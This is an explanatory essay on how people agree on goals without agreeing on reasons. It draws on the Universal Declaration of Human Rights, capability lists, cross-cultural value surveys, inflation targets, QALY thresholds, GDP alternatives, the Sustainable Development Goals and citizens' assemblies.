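Judges have to decide cases without waiting for agreement on a conception of justice. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) argued that they do this by reaching "incompletely theorized agreements", which take several forms.

| People agree on | They leave open | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A general principle | What it requires in particular cases | Racial equality is good, but is affirmative action? |
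| A more specific rule | Both the theory behind it and some of its applications | Government must not discriminate by race, but may it segregate prisons when tensions are severe? |
| The result of a case and a narrow reason for it | The deeper theory | A 60 mph limit is sensible and this driver broke it |

Constitutions often depend on agreement about general principles. Similarly, legislators may require a regulation to be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leave an agency to decide what that means. Sunstein was more interested in agreement on results. People can support a law protecting endangered species because they feel obligations to nature, want stable ecosystems, or think an obscure plant might provide a medicine. He contrasted this with Rawls's main concern, agreement on abstract principles among people who disagree about particular cases.

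People can reach an agreement of this kind quickly and without attacking each other's deepest beliefs, but it gives them little help in deciding the next case. Suppose three legislators agree to protect a rare frog for different reasons, one because it might have a medical use and another because of its role in the wetland. If chemists then show that the frog has no medical use, the first legislator has no reason to go on protecting it. If another species could fill the same role in the wetland, the second may lose interest too.

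Leaving the theory open can also preserve old weights. Sunstein quotes Stephen Breyer, who helped write the federal sentencing guidelines before he joined the Supreme Court, on why the Sentencing Commission relied on past practice instead of working out a rational scheme. Breyer invited critics to rank every crime by how much punishment it deserved and compare lists with their friends, and said the lists wouldn't match. Using past practice was a practical solution, but past sentences already reflected somebody's view of how robbery compares with fraud, and the new guidelines could carry that view forward without anyone having to defend it.

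### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

The best-known attempt to agree on goals without agreeing on reasons is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. Glendon (1998), in *Knowing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights*, describes how UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, set up a committee of leading thinkers to look for common ground between cultures. The committee sent a questionnaire to scholars and statesmen around the world. Mahatma Gandhi and Aldous Huxley replied, as did others writing from Chinese, Islamic, Hindu and socialist perspectives. The committee was surprised to find that the lists of basic rights they received were much alike.

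Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher on the committee, liked to tell a story about a visitor who was astonished that champions of opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of human rights. Somebody told the visitor that they agreed "on condition no one asks us why". Maritain explained the point in a speech to UNESCO's conference in Mexico in November 1947, which the Jacques Maritain Center's *The Range of Reason* reproduces. He was sure that only his own justification of human rights was sound, and he knew that others were just as sure of theirs. He thought it essential to know whether a Christian or a rationalist had the right justification, but he believed the two could write common principles of action even while they fought over that question.

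The questionnaire is weaker evidence of worldwide agreement than the story suggests. UNESCO printed 30 of the replies in 1949. In *Letters to the Contrary*, Mark Goodale published the surviving correspondence, including another 22 replies he found in archives and letters from people who explained why they refused to take part. Morris Ernst, a co-founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, thought the time for general resolutions about liberty had passed. Goodale concludes that the survey could not show that human rights are universal. The eminent people who chose to reply were also an unusual sample of their cultures. Their replies did not produce the Declaration, which a separate UN commission under Eleanor Roosevelt drafted. *UNESCO and the United Nations Rights of Man Declaration* describes UNESCO's attempt to shape the text as a failure.

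The anthropologist Melville Herskovits wrote one critical response, which he revised for the UN commission as the American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947). He argued that people develop their personalities through their culture, so respecting individuals requires respecting cultural differences. He added that science had found no way to rank cultures, and that standards are relative to the culture they come from. He concluded that a declaration based on Western values would not apply to humanity as a whole, and noted that colonial powers had already used claims of superiority to justify taking other peoples' land and freedom.

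The warning about colonial powers was well founded. Only four of the UN's 58 members were African, because European states still ruled most of the continent. But the statement also proposed its own worldwide standard, that people are free when they live as their society defines freedom. This offers little to a woman whose society defines her freedom as obedience to her husband. Herskovits hoped that people under an oppressive government could appeal to deeper values in their culture, but this helps only if the culture has such values. The association later changed its position. According to the American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* (2020), members voted in 1999 for a declaration that supported human rights and defended cultural difference, and Herskovits had written the earlier statement in a personal capacity.

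The General Assembly voted on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on 10 December 1948, with 48 countries in favour, none against, eight abstaining and two not voting (United Nations, 1948). The abstainers had different objections. South Africa, which was introducing apartheid, would not accept the ban on racial discrimination. Saudi Arabia considered some of the rights contrary to Islamic law, according to WABE's *Boundlessly Idealistic, Universal Declaration Of Human Rights Is Still Resisted*. The other six were communist states. Yugoslavia's delegate complained that 20 of the draft's 29 articles dealt with civil and political rights, and that none protected national minorities. Some supporters had doubts too. Egypt's delegate voted in favour but objected to the right to change one's religion, and to Muslim women's right to marry men of other faiths (United Nations, *183rd plenary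 meeting*, 1948).

The philosophers on UNESCO's committee expected more disagreement about what the rights meant, and which should give way when they conflicted, than about the reasons for them. This fits Glendon's account of the drafting, in which the drafters found it much easier to agree on the content of economic and social rights, such as education and a decent standard of living, than on how these related to older rights such as free speech. Britain wanted to put the economic and social rights in a separate document. The Soviet Union opposed anything that made them look inferior, and India's delegate pointed out that poor countries could provide them only gradually. The solution was Article 22, which calls these rights indispensable but adds, in a phrase from Roosevelt, that each state should realise them in line with its "organisation and resources".

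Everyone could accept that phrase because it left open how much a government must spend on schools before it builds anything else. The dispute returned when the UN turned the Declaration into binding treaties. In 1966 the UN adopted one covenant for civil and political rights and another for economic, social and cultural rights. The United States has ratified only the first, and China only the second.

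### A fixed list or an open one

Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen have had a similar argument about how to judge whether a society is doing well. Both reject income and happiness as the sole measure and look instead at "capabilities", meaning what people are really able to do and be. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may eat the same amount, but only the person fasting has the capability to be well fed.

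Nussbaum, an American philosopher, set out a list in *Women and Human Development* (2000):

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason
- affiliation with other people
- relations with other species
- play
- control over one's environment

Nussbaum wants every government to bring each citizen up to a minimum level of all ten capabilities, and presents the list as something that people with different religions could support in an overlapping consensus. More of one capability can't make up for falling below the minimum in another, so the list works like the minimums that Simon's satisficing job-hunter set for salary and climate. It also has the same gap, because it doesn't specify which capabilities a government should provide first if it can't afford all ten. Nussbaum calls that a tragic choice, in which citizens are wronged whatever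 the government does, and says the government should plan so that it won't face the choice again.

Sen has refused to fix a list. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004), he objected to theorists drawing up a single list for all purposes without public discussion. He accepted that people need lists for particular purposes, and he had helped to design the UN's Human Development Index, which covers only income, education and length of life. A study of severe poverty might need to cover only hunger, basic schooling and avoidable disease, while a study of a rich country would need to cover much more. Public discussion can also change what people think is important.

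Nussbaum replied that freedoms conflict, so supporting capabilities in general isn't enough. For instance, rich people's freedom to fund political campaigns can reduce everyone else's political influence. She also has a point about who takes part in public discussion, since a village where women have little voice may produce a list that leaves out what they most need. Sen's openness seems better suited to setting priorities, and Nussbaum's list to protecting people who are ignored in public discussion. But she deliberately keeps the items general and leaves each country to specify them.

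### The same words with different meanings

The main objection to all these agreements is that people agree on words such as health, liberty and security but mean different things by them. A libertarian thinks high taxes reduce liberty, while a socialist may think they increase it by paying for the education that people need in order to choose how to live. "Security" can mean more police officers, or protection from the police. A society that adopts liberty and security as its goals may therefore have settled little about which policies to pursue.

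Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist, thinks this argument can't and shouldn't end. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argued that every consensus excludes somebody and reflects who currently holds power. When philosophers call a settlement reasonable, they hide this exclusion and make opposition look irrational. Rawls's theory is open to this criticism, because people who reject basic liberties have no place in the consensus that is supposed to justify those liberties. Mouffe wants democracies to turn enemies, who try to destroy each other, into adversaries, who fight hard but accept each other's right to exist. But her adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality and disagree only about what these mean, so she too relies on an agreement about principles, and somebody must decide who falls outside it.

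In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron criticised the boundary Rawls drew. He argued that people disagree about justice as deeply as they do about religion, so a theory can't accept one kind of disagreement and assume that the other will disappear. People still need shared laws, and Waldron thought the fairest way to make them was to give everyone an equal vote, even on questions of rights. Rawls had partly anticipated this objection in his 1987 essay, where he expected several political conceptions of justice to compete and thought the competition would improve them. Allowing several conceptions makes a consensus easier to reach but less able to settle disputes.

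Voting doesn't remove the need for agreement either. Citizens must accept the voting system, and they can disagree about it for the same moral reasons they disagree about other issues. Waldron could answer that people need some procedure and that equal votes at least show equal respect. That answer is persuasive unless a majority keeps outvoting the same minority.

The 1948 vote suggests that agreed wording can have some meaning. South Africa would have had no reason to abstain if "without distinction of any kind" had been an empty phrase. Broad principles can rule out the clearest violations even when they don't settle harder cases, and critics can quote them against a government that has signed them.

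### Values, order and weights

People can agree on which values matter and still disagree about how to rank or weight them. Suppose a city has three ways to spend a grant, and its residents agree on how much each option would do for health and for security.

| Plan | Health | Security |
|---|---|---|
| New clinics | 8 | 3 |
| Some of each | 6 | 6 |
| More police | 2 | 7 |

If health has weight w and security has weight 1 − w, the clinics score 3 + 5w, the mixed plan always scores 6, and the police score 7 − 5w. The police are best if w is below 0.2, the clinics if it is above 0.6, and the mixed plan in between.

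Agreeing that both values matter therefore rules out none of the plans. If the residents also agree that health matters more, w is above 0.5 and they can rule out spending everything on police. They may still disagree about the other plans. If the weight on health is 0.55, the clinics score 5.75 and lose to the mixed plan, but if it is 0.7, they score 6.5 and win. However, residents don't need to agree on an exact weight. If all their weights fall between 0.2 and 0.6, they will all choose the mixed plan. Sen has long argued that such partial agreement can be enough for many decisions.

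### What surveys find

In *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (2001), the psychologists Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi found considerable agreement across nations about how values rank in importance. They used representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, and checked the results with schoolteachers in 56 nations and students in 54. People rated how important various values were as guides in their own lives. On average, they rated benevolence (caring for people close to them), self-direction and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) highest. Security, conformity, achievement and pleasure came in the middle, and power, tradition and stimulation came at the bottom. In 83% of samples, the ranking had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the worldwide one.

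A correlation of 0.80 leaves room for important differences. Two countries can rank ten values identically except for swapping the first and fifth, and still have a correlation of 0.81 on the usual measure for comparing rankings. That swap could mean that one country puts conformity where the other puts benevolence. National averages also hide disagreement between people in the same country, and teachers and students may resemble each other more than other people do. These were also personal priorities, and someone who cares little about power in their own life may still want a powerful state.

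The Indian writer and politician Humayun Kabir told UNESCO in the 1940s that the days of divergent conceptions of human rights were "gone for good", a remark later reprinted in The UNESCO Courier. More recent survey evidence counts against him. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed answers given by 406,185 people in 76 national cultures between 1981 and 2022, and found that values had moved apart globally. The divergence was sharpest on tolerance and self-expression, and especially marked between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Neighbouring countries, however, had become more alike. These findings don't contradict Schwartz and Bardi, since countries can rank ten broad values similarly and still move apart on particular questions. But agreement between regions on what liberty requires now looks harder to reach than it did in 1981.

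Support for a principle can shrink when people have to apply it. In 2025 The Future of Free Speech, a research centre at Vanderbilt University, published a survey of 33 countries in which most people supported free speech in general and the right to criticise their government. Far fewer would allow statements that offended a religion or a minority, or insults to the national flag.

The largest body of evidence on moral trade-offs comes from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a driverless car should hit if its brakes failed. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2018) collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Worldwide, people tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. But the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries, and the preference for humans over pets was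 weaker in a group that included much of Latin America.

The visitors had chosen to play, and were probably younger and more interested in technology than most people. The game also forced them to choose between two groups. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) let people say that a car should treat both groups equally, many preferred that to choosing by personal features. In 2017, a German government commission rejected choosing by age, so a state may be unwilling to adopt even a widespread preference.

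Awad and another group of colleagues (2020) then asked 70,000 people in 42 countries about three ways of sacrificing one person to save five from a runaway trolley. In every country, people found it most acceptable to divert the trolley onto a track where it would kill one person, less acceptable to divert it onto a loop where it would stop only because it hit somebody, and least acceptable to push someone off a footbridge to stop it. But the share of people who approved of each sacrifice varied widely from country to country.

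## Shared public goals in practice

A government that adopts a goal has to fund it, usually at the expense of something else that voters want, whereas people can answer a question about a runaway trolley without giving anything up. In February 1960 President Eisenhower asked Henry Wriston, a former university president, to lead a Commission on National Goals. In his *Letter to Dr. Henry Wriston on His Acceptance of the Chairmanship* (1960), he hoped for "a broad outline of coordinated national policies" for the next decade and longer.

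The archivist William Lewis describes how the commission worked in *U.S. President's Commission on National Goals* (1966). Private donors funded the commission, and its eleven members, all men, included a judge, a trade union leader and the head of the chemicals firm DuPont. The members chose fifteen topics, such as education, farming and economic growth, found an author and a panel of advisers for each, and then approved or rejected the drafts.

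They could agree on so much partly because they didn't have to fit all fifteen goals into one budget. In a 1966 study that started from their list, Leonard Lecht of the National Planning Association estimated that reaching all the goals together would cost more in 1975 than the whole economy was likely to produce. The Brookings Institution, President Nixon's staff and others also tried to set goals during the decade of failed attempts that Rittel and Webber looked back on. Some narrower public goals have lasted much longer.

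### One number for a central bank

An inflation target gives a public body a clear numerical goal. Inflation is how much the price of a typical basket of goods and services rises over a year. New Zealand set the first formal target in 1990, and dozens of countries have since set their own, many at 2%. In Britain the finance minister, known as the Chancellor, sets the target, and a nine-member committee at the Bank of England chooses the interest rate it thinks will meet it. When the interest rate goes up, people borrow and spend less, so businesses find it harder to raise prices. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor must write to the Chancellor to explain why.

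Governments have a good reason not to set interest rates themselves. A rate cut just before an election creates jobs quickly, while most of the inflation comes later. Workers and firms who expect this will raise wages and prices in advance, so the country gets the inflation without a lasting gain in jobs. Officials with fixed terms and a published target can more believably promise low inflation. Some governments had earlier set targets for the money supply, but it became a poor guide to inflation, which is broadly consistent with Goodhart's law.

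Some central banks have a single mandate, with stable prices as their overriding aim. The US Federal Reserve has a dual mandate, set by Congress in 1977, to promote both maximum employment and stable prices. The two aims usually call for the same policy. If people stop spending, unemployment rises and inflation falls, and a lower interest rate helps with both. The aims conflict when something like an oil shortage both raises prices and destroys jobs.

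Economists often score the results by adding the squared distance of inflation from its target to λ times the squared distance of unemployment from a sustainable level. A lower score is better, and λ is the weight on jobs. Suppose the inflation target is 2% and the sustainable unemployment rate is 5%.

| Policy | Inflation | Unemployment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise interest rates sharply | 2% | 7% | 4λ |
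| Raise them gently | 3% | 5.5% | 1 + 0.25λ |

The sharp rise is better if λ is zero, and the gentle rise is better if λ is more than about 0.27. Congress never gave the Federal Reserve a value for λ, so its officials have to judge how much unemployment is worth accepting to bring inflation down.

Single and dual mandates differ less in practice, because banks with a single mandate usually allow themselves a couple of years to return inflation to its target. The Bank of England must also support growth and employment, but only as far as stable prices allow, which is a lexicographic ordering like the cautious taxi's. New Zealand has tried both kinds of mandate. A Labour-led government added employment to its central bank's aims in 2018. Waatea News' *Beyond the Bottom Line* quotes the agreement in which two parties of the next government promised to "remove the dual mandate", and Parliament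 did so in December 2023. Both governments kept the inflation target, so the parties agreed on the need to control prices but disagreed about how much weight to give jobs.

Even this single number depends on a choice of weights. Statisticians weight each item in the basket by total household spending on it, so people who spend more have more influence on the index. Britain's target also uses an index that leaves out most of the cost of owning a home. Some people dispute these choices, but the target has survived, probably because nobody has to treat low inflation as the purpose of government. Elected politicians still make the decisions about schools and hospitals.

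### Comparing treatments

Health services that want to compare hip replacements with cancer drugs need a common unit. Many use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which combines how long people live with how well. A year in full health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0. Researchers use surveys to find the values in between. In one common method, people say how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with a particular illness. If the answer is eight, a year with the illness counts as 0.8.

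Suppose a patient would live for four years at a quality of 0.5 with the usual treatment, and for five years at 0.8 with a new drug. The usual treatment provides 4 × 0.5 = 2 QALYs and the drug provides 5 × 0.8 = 4. If the drug costs an extra £64,000, each additional QALY costs £32,000.

Oregon tried to rank almost all of medicine in this way. In 1989 its legislature decided to extend Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, to more residents by paying for fewer treatments. An eleven-member commission collected estimates of costs and benefits, and used a telephone survey of about 1,000 residents to value different symptoms. In May 1990 a computer ranked some 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments by cost-effectiveness. Splints for jaw pain ranked just above surgery for appendicitis, which can be fatal if untreated.

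David Hadorn, a doctor who studied the list, published the figures behind this result in 1991. A splint for jaw pain cost $98.51 and improved quality of life by 0.16 for five years, a gain of 0.8 QALYs. Removing an appendix cost $5,744 and improved it by 0.97 for 48 years, a gain of about 46.6 QALYs. Both treatments therefore cost about $123 per QALY, and under the formula, reducing jaw pain for 58 people was worth as much as preventing one death.

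The public hated the list, and the commission withdrew it. Hadorn thought it had ignored a powerful feeling that we must rescue an identifiable person whose life is in danger. Others blamed poor data. Many of the estimates were certainly crude, but better data would not have removed the problem, because any method that adds up benefits across people will let enough small benefits outweigh saving a life. Nozick would have objected to adding them up at all, since none of the 58 people gets a benefit nearly as large as the patient's.

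The commission then sorted treatments into 17 categories, put those that save lives and restore health near the top, and moved individual items by hand. It also took account of 47 public meetings, though most attendees worked in health care and few were on Medicaid. The 1991 list had 709 items, and the legislature agreed to pay for the first 587. The federal government rejected the plan in 1992 because it feared that the survey's values discriminated against disabled people. A revised version began in 1994 and lasted for decades, although Oregon agreed in 2022 to phase it out by 2027. Commissioners ranked the treatments and legislators decided how many to fund, so each group had a definite trade-off to settle.

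England has never had such a list. Its National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) usually assesses one medicine at a time and compares its cost per QALY with a threshold. According to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026), committees normally accepted a medicine that cost less than £20,000 per QALY. Between £20,000 and £30,000, they also considered factors such as uncertainty and innovation. They did not regard a medicine above £30,000 as cost-effective, so the drug in the example would have failed at £32,000.

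It would now have a chance, because the range has risen to £25,000–£35,000. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* reports that NICE announced the change on 1 December 2025, and that it was the first formal increase since 1999. The increase took effect in April 2026. The government made the decision, and ministers proposed new regulations to let them direct NICE to apply it. NICE already recommended 91% of the treatments it assessed, about 70 a year, and expects to approve three to five more each year.

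NICE's committees also make exceptions. The health service will pay about 10% more on average for some treatments that can cure a disease, and more for diseases that involve serious health inequalities, such as sickle cell disease. For very rare diseases the threshold is £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY. £3 million buys 10 QALYs at £300,000 each, but would buy 100 at £30,000. The exceptions bring the system closer to what many people think is fair, but they mean NICE doesn't maximise QALYs.

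Whether the higher threshold is a good idea depends on what the money would otherwise do. Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated from 2008 data that the health service gained one QALY for about every £13,000 it spent on existing care. At that rate, spending £64,000 on the new drug would give its users 2 QALYs, while other patients would lose almost 5. The estimate is old and uncertain, and extra funding would avoid the loss. But NICE said the change was also meant to support the life sciences industry and the wider economy, which QALYs do not measure. The patients who lose are also hard to identify, so they are much less likely to campaign than patients waiting for a drug.

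### Adding up a country

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. It has weights too, which are prices. An hour of a lawyer's work usually adds more than an hour of a nurse's, and an hour that a parent spends looking after their own child adds nothing. If two parents paid each other to look after each other's children, GDP would rise, though the children might be no better off. GDP doesn't depend on who gets the income.

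Statisticians agreed on these rules to measure economic activity, and GDP measures it well. Simon Kuznets, who helped to develop national accounts in the 1930s, warned against judging a nation's welfare by its income. Politicians did so anyway, perhaps because GDP was a single number, published regularly.

The Human Development Index (HDI), which Sen helped to design, has been a rival to GDP since 1990. It scores health, education and income from 0 to 1. Health depends on life expectancy, with 20 years scoring 0 and 85 scoring 1. Education is the average of two measures of years of schooling. Income uses a logarithm, so doubling a small income raises the score as much as doubling a large one, up to a ceiling of $75,000 per person. Since 2010 the index has been the geometric mean of the three:

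HDI = (H × E × I)^(1/3)

The weights look equal, but they imply very different prices for a year of life. If L is life expectancy and y is income per person, adding a year to L raises the health score by a proportion of 1/(L − 20). A small increase in income raises the income score by a proportion of 1/(y ln(y/100)) for each dollar. An extra year of life expectancy therefore does as much for the index as about

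y ln(y/100) / (L − 20)

dollars of income per person. In a country with an income of $1,000 and a life expectancy of 60, that is $58. In one with an income of $50,000 and a life expectancy of 80, it is about $5,200. The economist Martin Ravallion found this in the real index, where the implied price of a year of life ran from under a dollar in Zimbabwe to several thousand dollars in rich countries. People in rich countries can pay more to live longer, but it is hard to believe that anyone would have approved these prices if they had seen them first. Officials who put a value on a statistical life at least publish the figure.

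Changing the weights can also reverse a ranking, as it did with the tenant's flats. For example, two invented countries, Arden and Belmar, could be ranked by a plain weighted average of their scores.

| | Health | Education | Income | Equal weights | Half the weight on health, a quarter on each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Belmar | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

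Belmar ranks first when health and income have equal weight, but Arden ranks first when health is given extra weight. Arden leads by 0.3 on health and Belmar by 0.4 on income, so Arden ranks higher whenever health has more than four-thirds of the weight of income. The ranking also reverses between the same two sets of weights when the scores are combined with a geometric mean.

### Wellbeing in the budget

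A government can also keep its measures separate and let ministers weigh them. New Zealand did this in 2019 with a "Wellbeing Budget" that had five priorities, including mental health and children's wellbeing. The Treasury's framework for living standards had twelve areas of current wellbeing, such as health, housing and social connections. Departments used it to describe what their spending proposals would achieve, but it had no formula for combining the twelve areas into a single total.

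The New Zealand Treasury (2019) argued that economic and fiscal figures gave ministers limited help in judging the broader effects of spending. The *Public Finance (Wellbeing) Amendment Act 2020*, which came into force on 1 July 2020, required every government to state the wellbeing objectives that guided its budget and required the Treasury to report periodically on the country's wellbeing.

Both requirements ended exactly six years later, on 1 July 2026, after a new coalition introduced New Zealand Parliament's *Public Finance Amendment Bill* (2025) to repeal them. Officials argued in the New Zealand Government's *Regulatory Impact Statement Public Finance Act Amendment Bill* (2025) that the wellbeing report dealt with matters that were beyond the Treasury's fiscal role and that other public bodies could cover. The economist Brian Easton disagreed in Pundit's *Why Wellbeing?*, writing that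 the repeal went against the direction society was moving.

The 2020 law let a government choose its own objectives, which made the law easy for governments to accept. It also made the law easy to repeal, since ministers could drop it without abandoning any particular promise on health or housing. The same country's inflation target has outlasted several changes of government. A single case can't show that narrow goals last longer, and independent central banks have other defenders, including investors who would react badly if a government abandoned the target.

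The United Nations is attempting something similar on a larger scale. In May 2025 the Secretary-General appointed a group of experts, led by the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig, to recommend a limited set of indicators that any country could use alongside GDP. According to the *Interim Progress Report* (2025), the group's mandate comes from an agreement in which UN members accepted by consensus that countries rely too heavily on GDP. The group presented its final report in May 2026.

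In *Counting What Counts*, the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP (2026) recommends a dashboard of 31 indicators with four parts: basic principles such as peace and human rights, current wellbeing, equity, and sustainability. Nearly half of the indicators come from the UN's existing development goals, so many countries already collect the data. Governments could adapt the dashboard to their own priorities. The group accepts that a long dashboard is not always the best tool for making high-level decisions or informing the public, and recommends that others develop a few headline indicators. Combining the 31 indicators into a single headline figure would require weighting them, which the group has left for later.

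A dashboard without weights can rank one country above another only if the first does at least as well on every indicator. Suppose two countries are equally likely to lead on each indicator, and their results on different indicators are unrelated. The chance that the same country leads on all of them is one in four with three indicators and about one in a billion with 31. Real indicators tend to improve together, so clear rankings are more common than that, but a minister choosing between hospitals and flood defences can rarely use the dashboard alone to decide.

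Governments have not yet adopted it. At informal United Nations talks on 22 and 29 June 2026, members questioned the experts and discussed what formal negotiations should cover.

### Seventeen goals and no ranking

The Sustainable Development Goals are the longest list with the widest agreement. The UN's 193 members adopted them in September 2015 and set 2030 as the deadline. The 17 goals include ending poverty, achieving gender equality and protecting the oceans, and they come with 169 more specific targets. The UN records that the General Assembly adopted them without a vote.

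The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) replaced a shorter list, the eight Millennium Development Goals. *What do the 2015 SDG negotiations teach us for a beyond-2030 framework?* (Von Haaren and Berger, 2026) describes how a few experts from international organisations drew up the earlier list in 2001. Many governments felt that the goals weren't theirs and were slow to act on them. The goals also applied only to poorer countries. In January 2011 Paula Caballero, an official in Colombia's foreign ministry, proposed a new set that would apply to all countries and give more attention to the environment.

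In 2013, governments set up a working group with 30 seats to draft the Sustainable Development Goals. So many countries wanted to join that 70 shared the seats, with Iran, Japan and Nepal sharing one. The chairmen, from Kenya and Hungary, spent the first year on expert briefings and discouraged negotiation. When delegates began to propose targets, they and outside organisations produced more than 300. A draft in June 2014 had 212, and the group adopted 169 that July after a session that ran until 3:45 in the morning. The group's instructions had asked for goals that were few in number and easy to communicate, and Japan's delegate complained that the result was not "tweetable". The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *13th Session of the UN General Assembly’s (UNGA) OWG on SDGs* (2014) reports that most delegates were not completely satisfied.

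The list was long partly because adding items helped win support. Donor countries wanted targets on money and technology under a single goal, while developing countries wanted them under every goal. The final text had 62 such targets across all 17 goals, though they were weaker than developing countries had asked for. A separate goal on inequality was restored after pressure from Latin American governments and campaigners.

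Where adding something didn't work, negotiators made the wording vaguer. Small island states helped to secure a goal on climate change, but it has no temperature target. Several targets had an "X" in place of a number, and when governments couldn't agree on the number, they wrote "substantially increase" instead. They also removed "rule of law" from the title of the goal on peace and justice but kept it in the text below. Von Haaren and Berger found that the chairs of the final talks deliberately used ambiguity to reach compromises.

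Governments never ranked the goals. In the United Nations' *Transforming our world*, they called eradicating poverty the greatest global challenge, but described all 17 goals as "integrated and indivisible". This is reasonable because the goals affect one another. Clean water improves children's health, and healthy children learn more at school. But some goals conflict. A new coal-fired power station may bring electricity and jobs to a poor region while making climate change worse, and a minister deciding whether to build it needs to know how much each goal matters. Governments also promised in the document to respect each country's own policies and priorities, so in practice every government chooses its own weights.

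Ranking the goals would probably have ended the talks. Oil producers could accept a climate goal alongside one for economic growth, but not above it. Conservative religious governments could accept a text that mentioned reproductive rights as long as they could focus on other goals. In 2014 developing countries resisted reopening the list at all, partly because they feared having to concede more on peace and justice.

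Governments have used this freedom. *Cherry-picking the Sustainable Development Goals* examined progress reviews that 19 countries had submitted to the UN, and found that the countries gave by far the highest priority to ending poverty and to economic growth. These may be sensible priorities for many countries, but if no country puts environmental goals first, those goals can be neglected everywhere. The Sustainable Development Goals have changed how officials talk about policy more than they have changed laws or budgets.

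Progress on the Sustainable Development Goals has been mixed. According to the United Nations' *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026*, 36% of the 139 targets with enough data to show a trend are on track or making moderate progress, 49% are moving too slowly and 15% have fallen below their 2015 level. Nearly a billion people have gained safe drinking water since 2015, and new HIV infections have fallen by about a third. None of the targets on gender equality is on track. The Daily Tribune's *Despite geopolitical headwinds and slow progress global commitment to SDGs holds strong* (2026) reports that a UN-backed research network, using a stricter measure, expects countries to achieve only 16% of the targets by 2030.

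These percentages give every assessed target equal weight, which the negotiators never agreed to. They also don't measure the effect of the goals. Drinking water might have improved just as fast without the goals, and war or a pandemic can undo progress however well the goals are chosen.

The agreement lost the support of its most powerful member, the United States, in March 2025. AP's *In 2015, Obama committed the US to achieving UN global goals* reports that the American diplomat Edward Heartney told the General Assembly that his country "rejects and denounces" the goals. He called them "soft global governance" that conflicted with American sovereignty, and objected to what he saw as their ideology on gender and climate. President Trump's first administration had ignored the goals, and President Biden's had supported them.

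Heartney was explaining that the United States opposed a resolution for an International Day of Peaceful Coexistence because it reaffirmed the goals. According to UN Photo's *General Assembly Holds 58th Plenary Meeting*, 162 countries voted in favour, the United States, Argentina and Israel voted against, and Paraguay and Peru abstained. Later, in its *Explanation of vote* to a UN disarmament committee, the United States distanced itself from parts of 16 resolutions that mentioned the goals, gender or a related UN agreement.

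Few governments have followed. Lafortune and Sachs note that 190 of the 193 members have submitted at least one review of their progress, while the United States has never submitted one. But submitting a review requires little of a government, and so does voting for a day of peaceful coexistence. Money is a better test of commitment, and official aid to poorer countries fell by 23% in 2025, the largest drop on record.

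The long list won wider support than its predecessor, but the open negotiations probably helped too, and nobody can separate the two effects. Governments plan to discuss in September 2027 how to continue after 2030. A shorter list with an order of priority would give ministers more guidance, but the countries whose goals came last would have less reason to sign it.

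## Experiments in helping citizens to agree

The diplomats who wrote the Sustainable Development Goals reached agreement by lengthening the list and softening the wording. Citizens might instead come to agree more through a few days of evidence and discussion, or through a better procedure for finding what they share. Surveys usually record what people think before they have heard the best case for the other side.

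### Ireland's assembly on abortion

In 1983 two-thirds of Irish voters approved the Eighth Amendment, which gave the unborn a constitutional right to life equal to the mother's. Many politicians later preferred not to reopen the question. In 2016 parliament referred it to a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people who study an issue together and make recommendations. A polling company recruited 99 members to match the adult population by sex, age, region and social class. Mary Laffoy, a Supreme Court judge, chaired the assembly.

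The members spent five weekends on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017. They heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners on both sides, listened to recordings of women describing their experiences, and talked in small groups. In secret ballots, 87% voted against keeping the amendment in full, and 64% voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons, though most of that 64% wanted a time limit. A parliamentary committee then recommended allowing this up to 12 weeks. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters approved the repeal, and the new law took effect in January 2019.

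The ballots recorded the members' final views but not how much those views had changed, and there was no comparison group. The wider public may have changed its views very little. In an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ, about three-quarters of voters said they had always known how they would vote. The assembly probably had more effect on politicians, who learned that a cross-section of the public would support a more liberal law than many of them had dared to propose.

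### America in One Room

In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answer a questionnaire, discuss the issues, and then answer it again in private. They don't have to reach a joint decision, so they feel less pressure to go along with the group. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a large deliberative poll called America in One Room. The research organisation NORC recruited 526 registered voters from its national panel, and all but three stayed to the end. Another 844 people answered the same questions without attending.

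The participants spent a long weekend in Dallas in September 2019. They read briefing papers that experts from opposing sides had checked, talked in groups of about 13 with a trained moderator, and put their questions to panels of experts who disagreed. They rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the weekend. Republicans and Democrats started far apart on 26 of these, with at least 15% of each party at opposite ends of the scale.

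The parties' average ratings moved closer together on 20 of the 26, while the control group hardly changed. The share of Republicans who wanted to admit fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. Republican support for letting people stay if they came to the country illegally as children rose from 36% to 61%.

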